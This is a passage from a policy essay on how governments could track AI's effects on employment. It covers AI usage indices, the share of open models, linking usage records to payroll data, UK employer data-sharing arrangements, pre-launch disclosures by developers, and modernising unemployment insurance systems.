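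| Layoffs, vacancies and unemployment by age | Monthly | Whether AI was the cause |

Usage records seem the most promising addition for preparing for a slow shock, because they reflect real use and are available long before employment changes. Anthropic's published index, which matches uses of Claude to occupational tasks, shows that use is concentrated in software development, technical writing and analysis. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* says the British government wants to use this index for "situational awareness".

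Hidden use of downloaded models is less of a problem for economic officials than for those watching for spies, because a single user can cause a serious break-in but only widespread use can change national employment. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6% of American consumers who used AI used open models, and a similar figure for businesses that Ramp covers. Records from the large closed-model companies would therefore include most American use for now. This could change, because the share of open models is growing quickly on services popular with heavy users.

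A greater difficulty is that a record of AI use does not show its effect. An accountant who asks Claude for help a hundred times a day may be doing twice as much work or may be about to lose their job, and the record would look the same. To find the effect, somebody has to link usage to payroll data. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2026), a Washington research organisation, proposes linking firms' answers about AI to existing data on who works for whom. It would also add questions about AI to the federal surveys of households and job openings, and have AI companies share more data with statistical agencies. With linked records, economists could compare hiring at firms that adopted AI with hiring at similar firms that didn't.

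Britain's institute can try some of this already. More than 20 large employers, including BT and Accenture, have promised it information on how they use AI, and it has inherited an arrangement with LinkedIn for data on skills and jobs. The UK government's *AI adoption insights agreement* asks the employers for aggregated figures, but its wording ("may include") leaves much of the content up to them. A company planning to cut a department has little reason to disclose that early. According to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, the institute is also due to open to cooperation with other G7 countries. That would help if firms in one country adopt AI sooner than those in another.

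None of these sources provides information about the more distant future. FedScoop's *AI Will Have a Major Impact on Labor Markets* (2025), an opinion article, complained that federal statistics describe the past, sometimes years late and only for the nation as a whole. It argued for an independent institute that would combine data from government, employers and schools into regional "headlight" reports on future jobs and skills. Early tests of models could contribute to such reports. For example, a college designing a two-year bookkeeping course would want to know what models will do by the time its students graduate. Again, the college would learn more from the trend across many models than from advance notice of the next one.

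If economic officials want information before a launch, they may not need access to the model itself. A developer could send a finance ministry the model's planned price, its results on an agreed set of office tasks, and the number of customers who will get it on the first day. The number of customers matters because firms avoid some installation costs when a model arrives as an update to software they already use. This information would fit on a page, and few people would need to see it.

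Early access would not give governments enough time for the slowest part of the work, which is modernising the software that pays benefits. Many American states still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems. During the pandemic, they took months to carry out emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Anthropic wants governments to modernise these systems whatever happens, and states can start without knowing anything about the next model.
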